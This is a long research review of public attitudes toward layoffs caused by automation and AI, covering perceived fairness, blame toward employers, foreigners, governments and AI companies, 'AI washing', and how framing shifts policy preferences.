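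Charness and Levine also tested whether it matters who gains. In Silicon Valley, layoffs with only two weeks' warning scored 1.00 for fairness when the chief executive's pay wasn't mentioned. The score was slightly lower, at 0.90, when he received a record bonus for introducing the technology or cutting costs, and much higher, at 1.48, when he turned his bonus down. They suggest that people are so used to such bonuses that they no longer find them shocking. American attitudes to executive pay may have changed since 1998.

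Workers who helped bring about their own replacement got more sympathy. Layoffs that followed from employees' own suggestions for raising productivity scored 1.37 in Canada and 1.39 in Silicon Valley, lower than layoffs due to new technology in both places. Charness and Levine explain this by reciprocity, since a firm shouldn't punish people for helping it. If Ruth's employer trained its AI system on the schedules she wrote over nineteen years, people may think the firm used her own work against her, though none of these experiments described such a case.

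Together, the studies suggest that people are less willing to excuse a firm on grounds of efficiency when customers get none of the benefit, and that a firm's gains alone don't lead to widespread condemnation. The research lacks an experiment that tells participants that profits rose and prices didn't, and that also varies whether the firm's rivals were already automating.

The answer matters for office work because the savings there are often too small to lower prices noticeably. Suppose Ruth and her six colleagues earned $60,000 each and the AI system costs $120,000 a year. The firm saves $300,000, which is half a per cent of its revenue if it sells $60 million worth of goods. In Magistro and colleagues' study, a 20 per cent price cut raised perceived fairness by 0.24 points, and a 50 per cent cut raised it by only another 0.09. People may therefore mainly care whether customers gain anything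 at all, but they may not notice a cut of half a per cent.

The excuse also helps a firm only if people believe it. The Stanford economists suspect that a firm may cite AI to hide another motive. Anyone who shares that suspicion has no reason to credit the firm with efficiency, and might judge it more harshly than a firm that admitted hiring too many people.

### Replaced by a robot, a colleague or a worker abroad

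*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019), by Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni, found that outside observers tend to prefer that a company replace its staff with other people and not with robots, though the reverse might be expected if people excuse automation. The research comprised eleven studies with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019). As observers, 67 per cent preferred human replacements, Workplace Insight (2019) reported. When their own job was at stake, only 40 per cent preferred to lose it to a person.

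The researchers attribute the reversal to self-worth. People compare themselves with other people more than with machines, so being replaced by a colleague hurts more. But people also saw robots as the greater threat to their future in the job market. Workers seem to expect the suspicion that may have led Werfel and colleagues' respondents to find more fault with someone replaced by a local person.

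Observers may prefer human replacements without condemning the employer who automates. Replacing a worker with a robot leaves one job fewer, so someone who wants there to be more jobs will prefer a human replacement, even if they think both employers are within their rights. Observers did report more anger, frustration and sadness about robots, but the anger could be directed at either the employer or the way the economy is going.

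*Collective Layoffs and Offshoring* (Granulo, Kranzbühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that consumers reacted more negatively to layoffs caused by offshoring than to layoffs for other reasons, such as automation. It draws on nine experiments with 5,568 people, 29,045 reactions to layoffs in an online community and 1,261 layoff announcements in the European Union. The researchers attribute the difference to an expectation that firms support members of their own society, which offshoring violates especially badly. Consistent with this, reactions were worse when the workers lived in the consumer's own country, when the firm was domestic and when most of its customers were too. According to *Outsourcing vs. Offshoring*, Knowledge at Wharton's account of the research, people regard automating a plant as inevitable or at least excusable, but see offshoring as a choice of profit margins over people.

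The comparison between offshoring and automation gives the clearest sign that sympathy for workers and condemnation of employers are separate. The Spaniards who chose between unemployed people in 2018 treated those who had lost jobs to offshoring and to technology about alike, but these consumers judged a firm that moved jobs abroad more harshly than one that automated. However, the studies asked different people different questions, and nobody seems to have put both questions to the same respondents. Some of the hostility to offshoring may also be directed at foreigners more than at the firm.

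A layoff may also be only relatively excusable. Puntoni says that any mass layoff violates the implicit contract between companies and citizens, and customers may punish a firm for it whatever the reason. Landsman and Stremersch (2020), in *The Commercial Consequences of Collective Layoffs*, studied 205 layoff announcements in the car industry and found that afterwards the firms' sales fell, their advertising became less effective and their customers became more sensitive to price. Customers may have disapproved of the layoffs, but they may also have worried that a struggling carmaker would not be around to supply parts.

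All of these experiments concern robots, software or automation in general. The closest evidence on AI itself is the survey by Simon Friis and James Riley, in which Americans accepted automation of nearly twice as many occupations once they imagined an AI that was better and cheaper than people. That suggests efficiency is a strong argument for AI too. Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) attributes the resistance to doubts about whether AI can do the work, not to ethical objections. But respondents still objected to automating many occupations even if the AI was better and cheaper. Doubts about AI's ability can't explain that, unless respondents didn't believe in such an AI.

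Between 94 and 96 per cent of respondents approved of AI as a tool that supports human workers, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business. Ruth's employer could truthfully describe its system that way, because its two remaining schedulers use it as a tool, but it could also truthfully say that the system replaced seven people. Whether the public thinks the decision was fair may depend on which description it hears.

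Some people will not accept efficiency as an excuse. In two studies of four uses of AI, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* finds that most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. A price cut is unlikely to change their minds. The studies weren't about job loss, though, and someone who objects to an AI judge on principle may not object to an AI scheduler.

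### What people expect and what employers report

How an employer carries out a layoff can matter far more than why. Charness and Levine compared harsh layoffs, which came with two weeks' warning, with gentle ones, in which employees knew that layoffs were likely and had four paid weeks to look for another job in the company. Those who didn't find one got severance pay, counselling and help with their résumés. When new technology was the cause, gentle layoffs were rated 2.30 in Silicon Valley and harsh ones 1.03. The gap was about the same in Canada. Changing the cause from falling demand to new technology moved the ratings by less than 0.15.

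Respondents didn't insist that the firm keep its workers. A firm that promised to avoid layoffs but might have to retrain people or move them to another city scored 2.01 in Silicon Valley, while a gentle layoff due to falling demand scored 2.12. Someone like Ruth might consider a year's pay as fair as a job three hundred miles away.

A small follow-up suggests that money is the most important part of the gentle package. Students asked train passengers in the San Francisco area about layoffs caused by new technology, with 30 people answering each version. The full package scored about 2.3, severance pay alone scored 2.0, and knowing that layoffs were likely but getting no severance scored only 1.4. These figures are rough because the groups were so small, and other studies have found that advance notice matters a good deal.

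In 2026, notice is something that many Americans say they expect. In a survey described in Just Capital's *23% of Execs Have No Plans for Displaced Workers* (2026), 64 per cent of the public and 57 per cent of investors expected companies to give advance notice of workforce changes. Just Capital, an American nonprofit that ranks companies on how they treat workers and communities, also asked corporate leaders what their own companies were doing about AI:

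| Support for workers laid off because of AI | Leaders who report it |
|---|---|
| Transition support | 31% |
| Advance notice of layoffs | 27% |
| Payments into an industry-wide fund | 13% |
| None of these measures | 23% |

The 64 and 27 per cent figures don't measure the same thing, so the gap between them is weaker evidence against employers than it looks. Only 19 per cent of the leaders reported significant job cuts so far, and a company that has laid nobody off has had no reason to give notice. Just Capital suggests this as one possible reason why so many have no programme. A fairer measure would be the share of companies giving notice among those that have cut jobs because of AI. Since more leaders report giving notice than report significant cuts, some must be counting small layoffs or policies they haven't yet had to use. Leaders may also describe their companies more generously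 than the workers would.

Employers will find it harder to argue that support isn't needed if the cuts come. The share of leaders who expect large-scale job losses rose from 13 to 22 per cent in one quarter. The share who think business should spend more than 5 per cent of its total AI investment on supporting displaced workers rose from 8 per cent in autumn 2025 to 17 per cent. At a firm like Ruth's, 5 per cent of a $120,000 system would be only $6,000, or about $860 for each of the seven schedulers, less than four days of Ruth's old pay.

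## Who gets the blame besides the employer

People who excuse Ruth's employer for replacing her with an AI system may blame nobody or someone else. Research on earlier automation suggests that people tend to blame a target they can picture. Immigrants, a rival country or a well-known chief executive are easier to be angry at than technological change, which people can't confront or vote out of office.

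### Threatened by machines, opposed to trade

Nicole Wu (2022) argues in *Misattributed Blame* that American workers whose jobs are at risk from machines often blame foreigners instead. She took 2,652 job descriptions, in respondents' own words, from the 2016 American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey, and matched them to official occupations. She then gave each a risk score from 0 to 1, based on an earlier estimate of how easily computers could take over the work. For example, a court clerk scores much higher than a fashion designer.

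People in riskier occupations were more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and to oppose free trade agreements. This held after Wu accounted for age, income, education, party, nationalism, attitudes to other ethnic groups, imports in the person's industry and the number of immigrants in the district. She found no clear link with views on offshoring, but those views hardly varied, since 70 per cent of all respondents wanted the government to discourage it and only 4 per cent wanted it encouraged.

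These results are correlations, and the survey didn't ask people whom they would blame for losing a job. Some workers in risky occupations may oppose trade because imports also threaten their jobs. To check this, Wu repeated the analysis with people whose work faces little foreign competition, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, and found that the link was about as strong or stronger. This check addresses the concern well for trade but less well for immigration, because restaurant servers may well compete with immigrants for work.

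Few Americans were thinking about automation in 2016, so workers who felt insecure about their jobs that year probably weren't worrying about software. Of 3,650 answers to a question about the country's most important problem, three mentioned automation or technology. In a separate Pew survey, two-thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of the work people do now within fifty years, but four-fifths thought their own jobs would still exist.

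Wu gives several reasons why foreigners get the blame. A factory that closes and reopens abroad makes a vivid news story, while automation mostly happens out of public view. Politicians can promise tariffs or a border wall, but few voters would give up cash machines to bring back bank tellers. Politicians can also use trade and immigration to set "us" against "them", and when Wu was writing, no prominent politician had done the same with automation.

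### Changing what people believe about the cause

To test whether the perceived cause of job losses matters, Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, varied it at random in two experiments, one with a nationally representative sample. Whether people attributed job losses to trade or to automation affected their support for international trade, the strength of their negative emotions and their belief that tariffs could bring manufacturing jobs back. Attributing even a single lost job to trade strengthened white Americans' sense of national superiority. Mutz also found that, as of 2018, public discussion attributed the loss of manufacturing jobs mainly to trade.

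Teaching people about automation does not seem to make them less hostile to foreigners. Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, tested this in three experiments. The information she gave people corrected their views of how far automation threatened American jobs. But according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), it neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor increased support for policies to prepare workers for new technology. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* reports that people kept their views on immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the bigger risk to jobs.

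Mutz and Zhang may both be right, because they changed different beliefs. Mutz changed what people believed had caused particular job losses. Zhang taught people about a general threat, and someone can accept that machines threaten jobs and still believe that immigrants do too. Zhang also suggested that people might feel threatened by outsiders for reasons other than jobs, in which case facts about the labour market wouldn't change their minds. That would weaken Wu's argument, since workers who dislike immigration for cultural reasons aren't wrongly blaming immigrants for job losses.

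Some evidence supports Wu. Ladreit surveyed Americans who read articles about layoffs at a food manufacturer. Those who had once lost a job to robots or foreign competition were more likely than others to support nationalist policies, but only if their article gave no cause for the layoffs.

It seems easier to turn people against trade than to reassure them about it. In experiments by Laura Alfaro and her co-authors, information linking trade to manufacturing job losses consistently increased support for limits on trade. Information about the jobs trade creates or the lower prices it brings also made people more protectionist, especially Republicans. The researchers think people interpret new information based on what they already believe.

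### Why politicians talk about offshoring

In *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) offer an explanation for this neglect that doesn't depend on voters being mistaken. They start by noting that by April 2020 Donald Trump had used "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528 tweets and "automation", "robot" or "technology" in 29.

Their model describes a voter who cares about the people who gain from an economic change and the people who lose. In their numerical example, both groups start with an income of 10. The change, which could be automation or offshoring, adds 10 to the total, but the winners gain 12.5 and the losers lose 2.5. Their incomes are now 22.5 and 7.5. The government can respond with either or both of these:

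- Transfers tax the winners and pay the losers, as unemployment benefits do. Some of the money is wasted on the way, and the waste grows with the size of the transfer.
- An intervention, such as a tariff or a limit on automation, blocks part of the change itself. It reduces the winners' gain and the losers' loss in proportion.

The winners gain five times as much as the losers lose, so an intervention costs the winners 5 for every 1 it restores to the losers. Under the example's assumptions about waste, a transfer that raises the losers from 7.5 to 8.5 costs the winners only about 1.7. A voter who cares only about incomes will therefore rely on transfers until the waste makes them as expensive as intervening.

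An economic nationalist also cares about where things are made. She wants a higher tariff and smaller transfers because tariffs reduce the country's dependence on imports. If her country exports technology, as the United States does, limiting automation would protect factory jobs but hurt an industry that makes the country strong, so she prefers to compensate the workers who lose out. Such voters are united on imports but divided on automation, so a politician who depends on them has good reason to talk about imports.

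To test this, Chaudoin and Mangini showed 3,154 Americans an article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan in the autumn of 2020. The article gave one of four causes at random. Respondents then rated their agreement with three federal responses from 0 to 100. The model makes predictions about the balance between responses, so the researchers calculated each one's share of a person's total agreement. These are the estimated shares for the October survey:

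| Cause of the layoffs | Limit automation | Limit car imports | Raise unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation developed by American firms | 28.2% | 32.3% | 39.5% |
| Automation developed by foreign firms | 30.5% | 32.0% | 37.4% |
| Jobs moved to another state | 29.4% | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| Jobs moved abroad | 29.8% | 33.8% | 36.4% |

The share for benefits was largest when American automation caused the layoffs and smallest when the jobs moved abroad, as the model predicts. But the difference is only about three percentage points, and the share for import limits was not detectably higher when jobs moved abroad than when they moved to another state. Only 63 per cent of respondents could identify the cause of the layoffs afterwards, so inattention may have hidden larger effects. The main analysis pools all respondents, so it doesn't show that nationalism produces the pattern. But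 reactions to automation and offshoring differed even when an article stated the cause plainly, so ignorance of the cause can't explain the difference.

The article about foreign automation is the most relevant to AI. Its respondents put more weight on limiting automation when foreign firms had developed it. By the same logic, people may be more willing to restrict the system that replaced Ruth if her employer bought it from a Chinese company rather than a Californian one.

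### When the news supplies a culprit

Most real layoffs have several possible culprits. When General Motors announced in late 2018 that it would close plants in the United States and Canada, President Trump attacked the company and its chief executive, Mary Barra. The company cited changing market conditions, while Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio criticised Trump for failing to negotiate a strong enough trade deal. Brutger and Guisinger (2024), in *Framing Layoffs*, found that more than 89 per cent of the newspaper articles they analysed blamed the government, General Motors or market forces.

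In the summer of 2020 they tested what such explanations do to readers. About 6,000 Americans and Canadians read a news report on the closures. The control group learned only about the closures and the job losses. Four other groups also read one explanation each:

- New American tariffs on steel and aluminium had raised the company's costs.
- Earlier cuts in tariffs had let in more foreign cars.
- The pandemic had reduced demand.
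- Buyers were abandoning traditional cars, and the company wanted to invest in electric and self-driving vehicles.

Everyone then chose whether the factories were closing because government policies had failed, because General Motors' management had failed, or for other reasons. The table adds the published effects to the control group's answers:

| Explanation in the report | Blamed government | Blamed General Motors |
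|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 51% |
| Tariffs raised costs | 45% | 33% |
| Lower tariffs let in competition | 34% | 44% |
| Pandemic | About 18% | 39% |

The explanation about changing tastes didn't detectably reduce blame on General Motors. Of the four explanations, it came closest to being about technology, though it concerned the cars, not how the company made them.

The pandemic story shows that a company can escape some blame even when nobody else takes it on. Readers shifted blame from General Motors to "other reasons" but not to the government. The tariff stories named a decision by identifiable people, and far more readers blamed the government. Party loyalty limited this, since conservative Americans were less likely than liberals to blame the government for tariffs that Trump had imposed. Canadian conservatives, who had no such loyalty, showed no similar pattern.

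Respondents could choose only one culprit, which may exaggerate these shifts. If a reader thinks General Motors is 60 per cent to blame and the government 40 per cent, the survey records her as blaming General Motors. If the tariff story moves her to 45 and 55, it records her as blaming the government, although her view has shifted by only 15 points. Asking people to divide 100 points among the culprits would avoid this.

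Naming new culprits changed opinions on trade policy and little else. The story about high tariffs raised support for reducing trade barriers by about 5 percentage points, and the story about foreign competition lowered it by about 3. None of the explanations changed support for unemployment benefits, wage supplements or retraining for the laid-off workers, in either country or at any point on the political spectrum. Readers who blamed the government for the closures wanted it to change the policy they held responsible, but they were no more inclined to have it pay the workers.

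The garment-plant experiment by Di Tella and Rodrik is weak evidence the other way. Bad management, the cause that most clearly puts someone at fault, was the only one that clearly raised demand for compensation, but its effect was only slightly larger than those of automation and falling demand.

People who blame the government for layoffs may not vote against whoever is in office. *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compares American counties that had large announced layoffs with similar counties in the same state that had none. The announcements reduced the Republican vote and increased the Democratic vote, but they didn't clearly change support for incumbents. Voters may have turned to the party they associate with helping workers, regardless of whom they blamed. The paper covers large layoffs in general, not only those due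 to technology.

### AI companies as a target

AI may be easier to blame than earlier automation was because its makers are constantly in the news and their chief executives talk publicly about replacing human work. Few people in 2018 could have named a company that made factory robots. Politicians have already begun to target AI companies, for instance with Elizabeth Warren's and Bernie Sanders's proposals to tax them.

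Some public anger is already aimed at AI developers. A photograph in Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) records a March 2026 protest in which people rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and marched to the office of another developer, xAI. They were calling for a pause in AI development, so layoffs may not have been their main concern. Garekar connects anger over layoffs with the signs residents put up against data centres in towns near Philadelphia. A data centre gives people a building to oppose, but residents also have reasons unrelated to jobs.

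No published poll seems to ask people to divide the blame for AI layoffs among employers, AI companies, investors and the government. The closest is a CBS News poll in which large majorities of Americans thought that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to gain more power and to replace human workers. Earlier research found that people tend to see automation as inevitable, or at least excusable, but a layoff seems less inevitable or excusable if someone wanted it to happen. Even so, a person who believes that an AI company hopes to replace schedulers can still hold a scheduler's employer responsible, because the employer decided to buy the system and whom to dismiss.

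People may blame the government for doing too little. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 67 per cent of American adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though some of them may care more about safety or the environment than about jobs. A teacher in Utah complained that the government was letting the companies do whatever they wanted. People could make a complaint about inaction like hers after almost any layoff, whereas the General Motors readers had blamed the government for changing tariffs.

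Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, which is close to the reasoning of nationalist voters in Chaudoin and Mangini's model. But in that poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workforce, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. So the wish to protect a leading American industry may be a weaker obstacle to limiting AI than the model implies. The poll didn't make people choose between the two goals, however, and some who rate both as important might put China first if they had to.

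Worry about AI and jobs is widespread enough to make blame a political issue, but worried people won't necessarily blame the same target. In June 2026, 53 per cent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, with little variation by age, gender or education. Someone who fears losing their job next year might blame their employer, while someone who fears for a teenage son might blame an AI company, because no employer has yet done anything to him.

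### Layoffs wrongly attributed to AI

The workers Wu studied faced a threat from machines but turned against foreigners. With AI, people could also make the opposite mistake and blame the technology when an employer has moved work abroad and says that AI was the reason.

The Australian airline Qantas announced 850 job losses in an overhaul built around AI with the consulting firm Accenture. Some of its office work will go to contractors abroad. According to *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026), the Australian Services Union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". The telecommunications company Telstra cut roles in an AI joint venture with Accenture and moved some of the work to India. Critics use the term "AI washing" for blaming AI for cuts that have other causes. These cases don't prove that either company misled anyone, since a firm can use AI to simplify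 a task and then send the remaining work abroad.

Firms that offshore jobs would have a reason to falsely blame AI, because consumers judge offshoring more harshly than automation. If Ruth's employer had sent her work to a cheaper office overseas, it could expect a milder reaction by saying that new software had replaced her. Some of the public's anger might then go to the AI company, and people might call for limits on AI that would not have saved her job. Di Tella and Rodrik found the reverse mismatch when respondents who had read about automation chose import restrictions.

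Nobody knows how common such misattribution is. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) called the evidence behind companies' claims patchy. Human Resources Director reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-data firm Lightcast want employers who cite AI to name the work it changes. The public would find that test useful too. Ruth's employer could pass it by pointing to the drafting of delivery schedules, but nobody can check the claim of a firm that mentions only "AI-driven efficiency".

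Workers' own accounts don't settle whether AI caused their job losses. In Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI*, 73 per cent of 139 Americans who had lost a job in the year before August 2025 said that AI had nothing to do with it, and 13 per cent (about 18 people) said that AI had replaced their role or reduced the need for it. The survey was done before the much larger cuts attributed to AI in 2026. Workers may also not know the real reason they were dismissed.

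In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios points out that research suggests a smaller share of actual losses. But a question that includes "someone you know" produces high numbers even when the event is rare. Suppose AI has cost one person in fifty a job, and each respondent thinks of 15 acquaintances as well as themselves. If the losses are spread evenly, the chance that none of the 16 has lost a job to AI is 0.98^16, or about 72 per cent. The other 28 per cent of respondents would correctly answer yes. So the poll doesn't show that young people are misattributing job losses, although some of them probably are.

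### Whether describing AI as an agent changes blame

The phrase "AI took her job" leaves out the manager who decided to buy the system. If such phrases make AI seem to have intentions, people might blame the AI instead of the humans involved.

Describing a failing company as dying makes it sound more like a victim than a culprit. Brutger and Guisinger cite a 2011 study by Williams, Davidson and Yochim, who found that when journalists used this wording, readers shifted blame from the companies to the government, the economy and consumers.

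*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human-like language changes whom people hold responsible for harms. Between January and May 2026, Americans read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. One version described how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system by their responsibility for harms in short scenarios, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

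Human-like language made little or no difference to these rankings when the researchers combined the results for the two kinds of AI. For language models alone, the evidence on the developer or deployer favoured no effect, while the evidence on the user and the AI system was inconclusive. Another group thought worse of AI's effect on society after reading alarming articles about AI catastrophe, but held users and developers about as responsible as before.

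Of the 815 people in the analysis, 97 read the alarming articles. They read them in a single session, which can't show what years of hearing "AI took her job" might do. The scenarios also differ from a layoff. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours has malfunctioned, so people look for whoever should have prevented the mistake, but the system that replaced Ruth worked as intended, and the harm came from the decision to use it.

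The list of culprits also makes the result harder to apply to layoffs. It combined the developer and the deployer in one answer, but in Ruth's case the developer is the AI company and the deployer is her employer. Wording that shifted blame from one to the other would not change the ranking. A vignette experiment could compare "an AI system replaced seven schedulers" with "the company replaced seven schedulers with an AI system" and offer the AI company and the employer as separate answers.

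## How framing AI job loss changes opinion, and what it leaves unchanged

Newspaper readers who learned why General Motors was closing plants changed their minds about who was to blame, but not about how much help the workers should get. Experiments on framing often produce this result. Framing means presenting the same event so that a different cause, cost, benefit or culprit stands out. For example, Ruth's employer could truthfully announce either that AI has replaced seven schedulers or that it has freed two from routine drafting.

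Researchers usually measure how a frame affects people's beliefs about technology and jobs and their support for policies. They rarely ask whether a displaced worker deserves help, and support for a policy is an imperfect measure of that judgment. Someone may want a larger basic income because they sympathize with people like Ruth or because they expect to need it themselves.

### A speech for AI, against it or in between

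*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Three groups each read a different version of a short speech about automation and AI by a fictional politician, and a control group read nothing. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain, mixed the two predictions and promised both kinds of policy. Participants who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

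Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and wrote down two arguments for their answer, which a language model sorted into categories. In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The table gives the change from the control group, in percentage points:

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses | Made a pro-market argument |
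|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | +8.3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | +2.9 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | None detected |

The 2.6-point fall is the least certain of the effects on demand for intervention, because it wasn't statistically significant in a simpler test that didn't adjust for respondents' characteristics (p = 0.095). The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but by only 2.7 in Germany, where the effect wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap between Italy and Germany is larger than chance would usually produce.

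The speeches mostly affected people whose existing views they contradicted. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about technology and jobs, and the other two raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. In the experiments on trade, by contrast, even good news made many Americans more protectionist.

Respondents could also choose as many as they liked of nine policies. All three speeches slightly raised support for redistributive policies, such as minimum wages, a universal income and higher unemployment benefits. The optimistic and pessimistic speeches made opposite predictions about how many people would need such help, so the predictions probably didn't cause the rise. Perhaps any speech about the subject makes people choose more policies. Content mattered more for policies aimed at the technology.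 Readers of the pessimistic speech were more likely than readers of the optimistic one to want a robot tax, and the optimistic and balanced speeches each raised support for innovation tax credits by more than 3 points.

### Wanting action and signing for it

Near the end of the survey, respondents could say that they were willing to sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org, each of which matched one of the speeches. About 43 per cent of the sample said they would sign. About 3 per cent actually did after following a link on the last page, so only one in fourteen of those who promised a signature delivered it. The next table adds the published effects to the control group's answers, with rounding:

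| Speech | Would sign optimistic petition | Would sign balanced petition | Would sign pessimistic petition | Would sign any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 16% | 17% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 11% | 17% | 15% | 42% |
| Balanced | 9% | 17% | 16% | 42% |
| Pessimistic | 11% | 17% | 18% | 46% |

No speech clearly made people more willing to sign. The optimistic speech reduced willingness by 3.0 points and the balanced one by 3.5. Battiston and colleagues conclude that a politician who raises AI as an issue may shift opinion but will not mobilise people, which would help explain why party leaders said so little about it.

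The balanced speech is the most puzzling because it raised demand for intervention but lowered willingness to sign a petition. The drop in willingness came mainly from people who had no clear view about AI and jobs at the start. After hearing that AI may both destroy and create jobs, such a person can reasonably decide that the government should do something while feeling less sure what it should do, and signing a petition means committing to a particular answer. Signing probably also takes some anger, and in a later survey respondents associated the balanced petition least with anger and fear.

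The speeches may also have unintentionally lowered willingness. Each ended with a politician's promise to act, and readers who think a politician is already handling the problem have less reason to sign anything. The alarm in the pessimistic speech may have offset this effect. An experiment could test this explanation by leaving out the promise.

Both speeches reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 5 points in the United States. In Germany and Italy the drop was between 1 and 3 points and could be chance. These figures measure what people said they would do. Battiston and colleagues could count how many people clicked through to the petitions after each speech, but they couldn't match signatures on the website to the speeches. If one in fourteen promises turns into a signature, a 3-point drop in promises means a drop of about 0.2 points in signatures.

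Alarming messages may also discourage people. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) reports two experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some read that AI replaces jobs and others that it creates them. Those who read that it replaces jobs reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. In Battiston's survey, by contrast, the optimistic message lowered willingness to act.

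The two studies asked about different kinds of action, which may explain why their results conflict. Signing a petition takes a minute, and a grievance is reason enough to do it, but getting involved in how AI develops makes sense only to someone who thinks politics can influence it. The second study also compared an alarming message with a hopeful one, so the hopeful message may have encouraged people as much as the alarming one discouraged them.

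### Saying that the rich gain at workers' expense

Jeffrey (2021), in *Automation and the future of work*, ran an experiment with 2,500 people in the United Kingdom. When she made people feel more vulnerable to automation, their support for redistribution stayed the same or fell. Support rose when she added rhetoric that made the resulting inequality seem unfair. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, reports in an account also titled *Automation and the future of work* that this rhetoric argued the rich benefit from automation at the expense of workers.

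People who read a warning about risk learn only that some workers will be in need. The rhetoric also identifies someone who gained what the workers lost, which gives a reason why that person in particular should pay. The news-style stories that Ladreit and Magistro's team used identified no such person, and they did not change policy preferences.

The rhetoric worked best on more educated people. In 2021 most people thought of automation as a threat to workers without degrees, so educated respondents were probably reacting to what happened to others. AI threatens their own jobs, so they might respond to the same argument about AI for more selfish reasons. It's harder to explain why feeling vulnerable would lower support for redistribution. Van Oorschot's point that people in weaker positions have the most to lose if the money goes to someone else may also apply here.

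It is debatable how much responses to this rhetoric reveal about sympathy. Telling people that "the rich are gaining at your expense" already gives them most of an argument for taxing the rich, so respondents may have accepted the policy along with the premise, or guessed what the researcher wanted to hear. A stronger test would be to tell people only that profits rose and wages fell, and see whether they conclude on their own that this is unfair.

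### Giving the job losses a date

People tend to discount distant threats, so a warning that AI will soon replace workers might affect opinion more than a warning about 2060. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, in 2026, 2030 or 2060, with one group for each date. A control group read no forecast.

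According to its abstract, UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) found that forecasts with earlier dates did not generally make people more worried. Analyzed together, the three forecasts did raise concern about technological unemployment. But whether analyzed separately or together, they did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

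Only the 2060 forecast raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim that disruption was imminent (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). That is possible, but one forecast having a significant effect when two others did not is weak evidence that their effects differ. With about 610 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference from the control group is about 0.11 standard deviations. If the 2060 forecast raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 forecast by 0.09, only the first effect would be significant, though the two differ by just 0.04.

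Given the same margin, the experiment could have missed small effects on policy, but its results make it unlikely that a date alone would produce a large new demand for help. A forecast is also a weak way to make a threat feel close, because it is easier to doubt an expert's date than it would be for Ruth's former colleagues to doubt that the schedulers are gone.

### Telling workers about their own jobs

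Readers of forecasts about the whole economy can't tell whether they themselves will lose out. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) asked 4,284 American workers and job seekers how likely they were to lose a job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of "automation, robots and artificial intelligence". The average answer was 35 per cent. The researchers then told some respondents the average risk for their own occupation and gave the others no information.

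The number was the average of what workers in the same occupation had guessed about their own jobs in a 2020 survey. One version of the message attributed it to expert economists at Oxford, who had analysed the survey, and another attributed it to people in similar jobs. The second version had a slightly greater effect on support for redistribution.

Everyone gave their own estimate first, so the researchers knew who had received bad news. If the average for waiters was 45 per cent, a waiter who had guessed 20 got bad news and one who had guessed 70 got good news. Workers who got worse news preferred a higher income tax and a higher basic income. Bad news raised support for government-funded adult retraining, and good news lowered it. Workers who got bad news became more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation themselves.

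The largest effects came from telling workers that their risk was 50 to 100 points higher than they had guessed. This raised their preferred average tax rate by 4 percentage points and their preferred basic income by 77 log points, or slightly more than double (e^0.77 ≈ 2.2). Few workers can have received such news, since they had to have guessed very low and belong to an occupation whose members were unusually worried.

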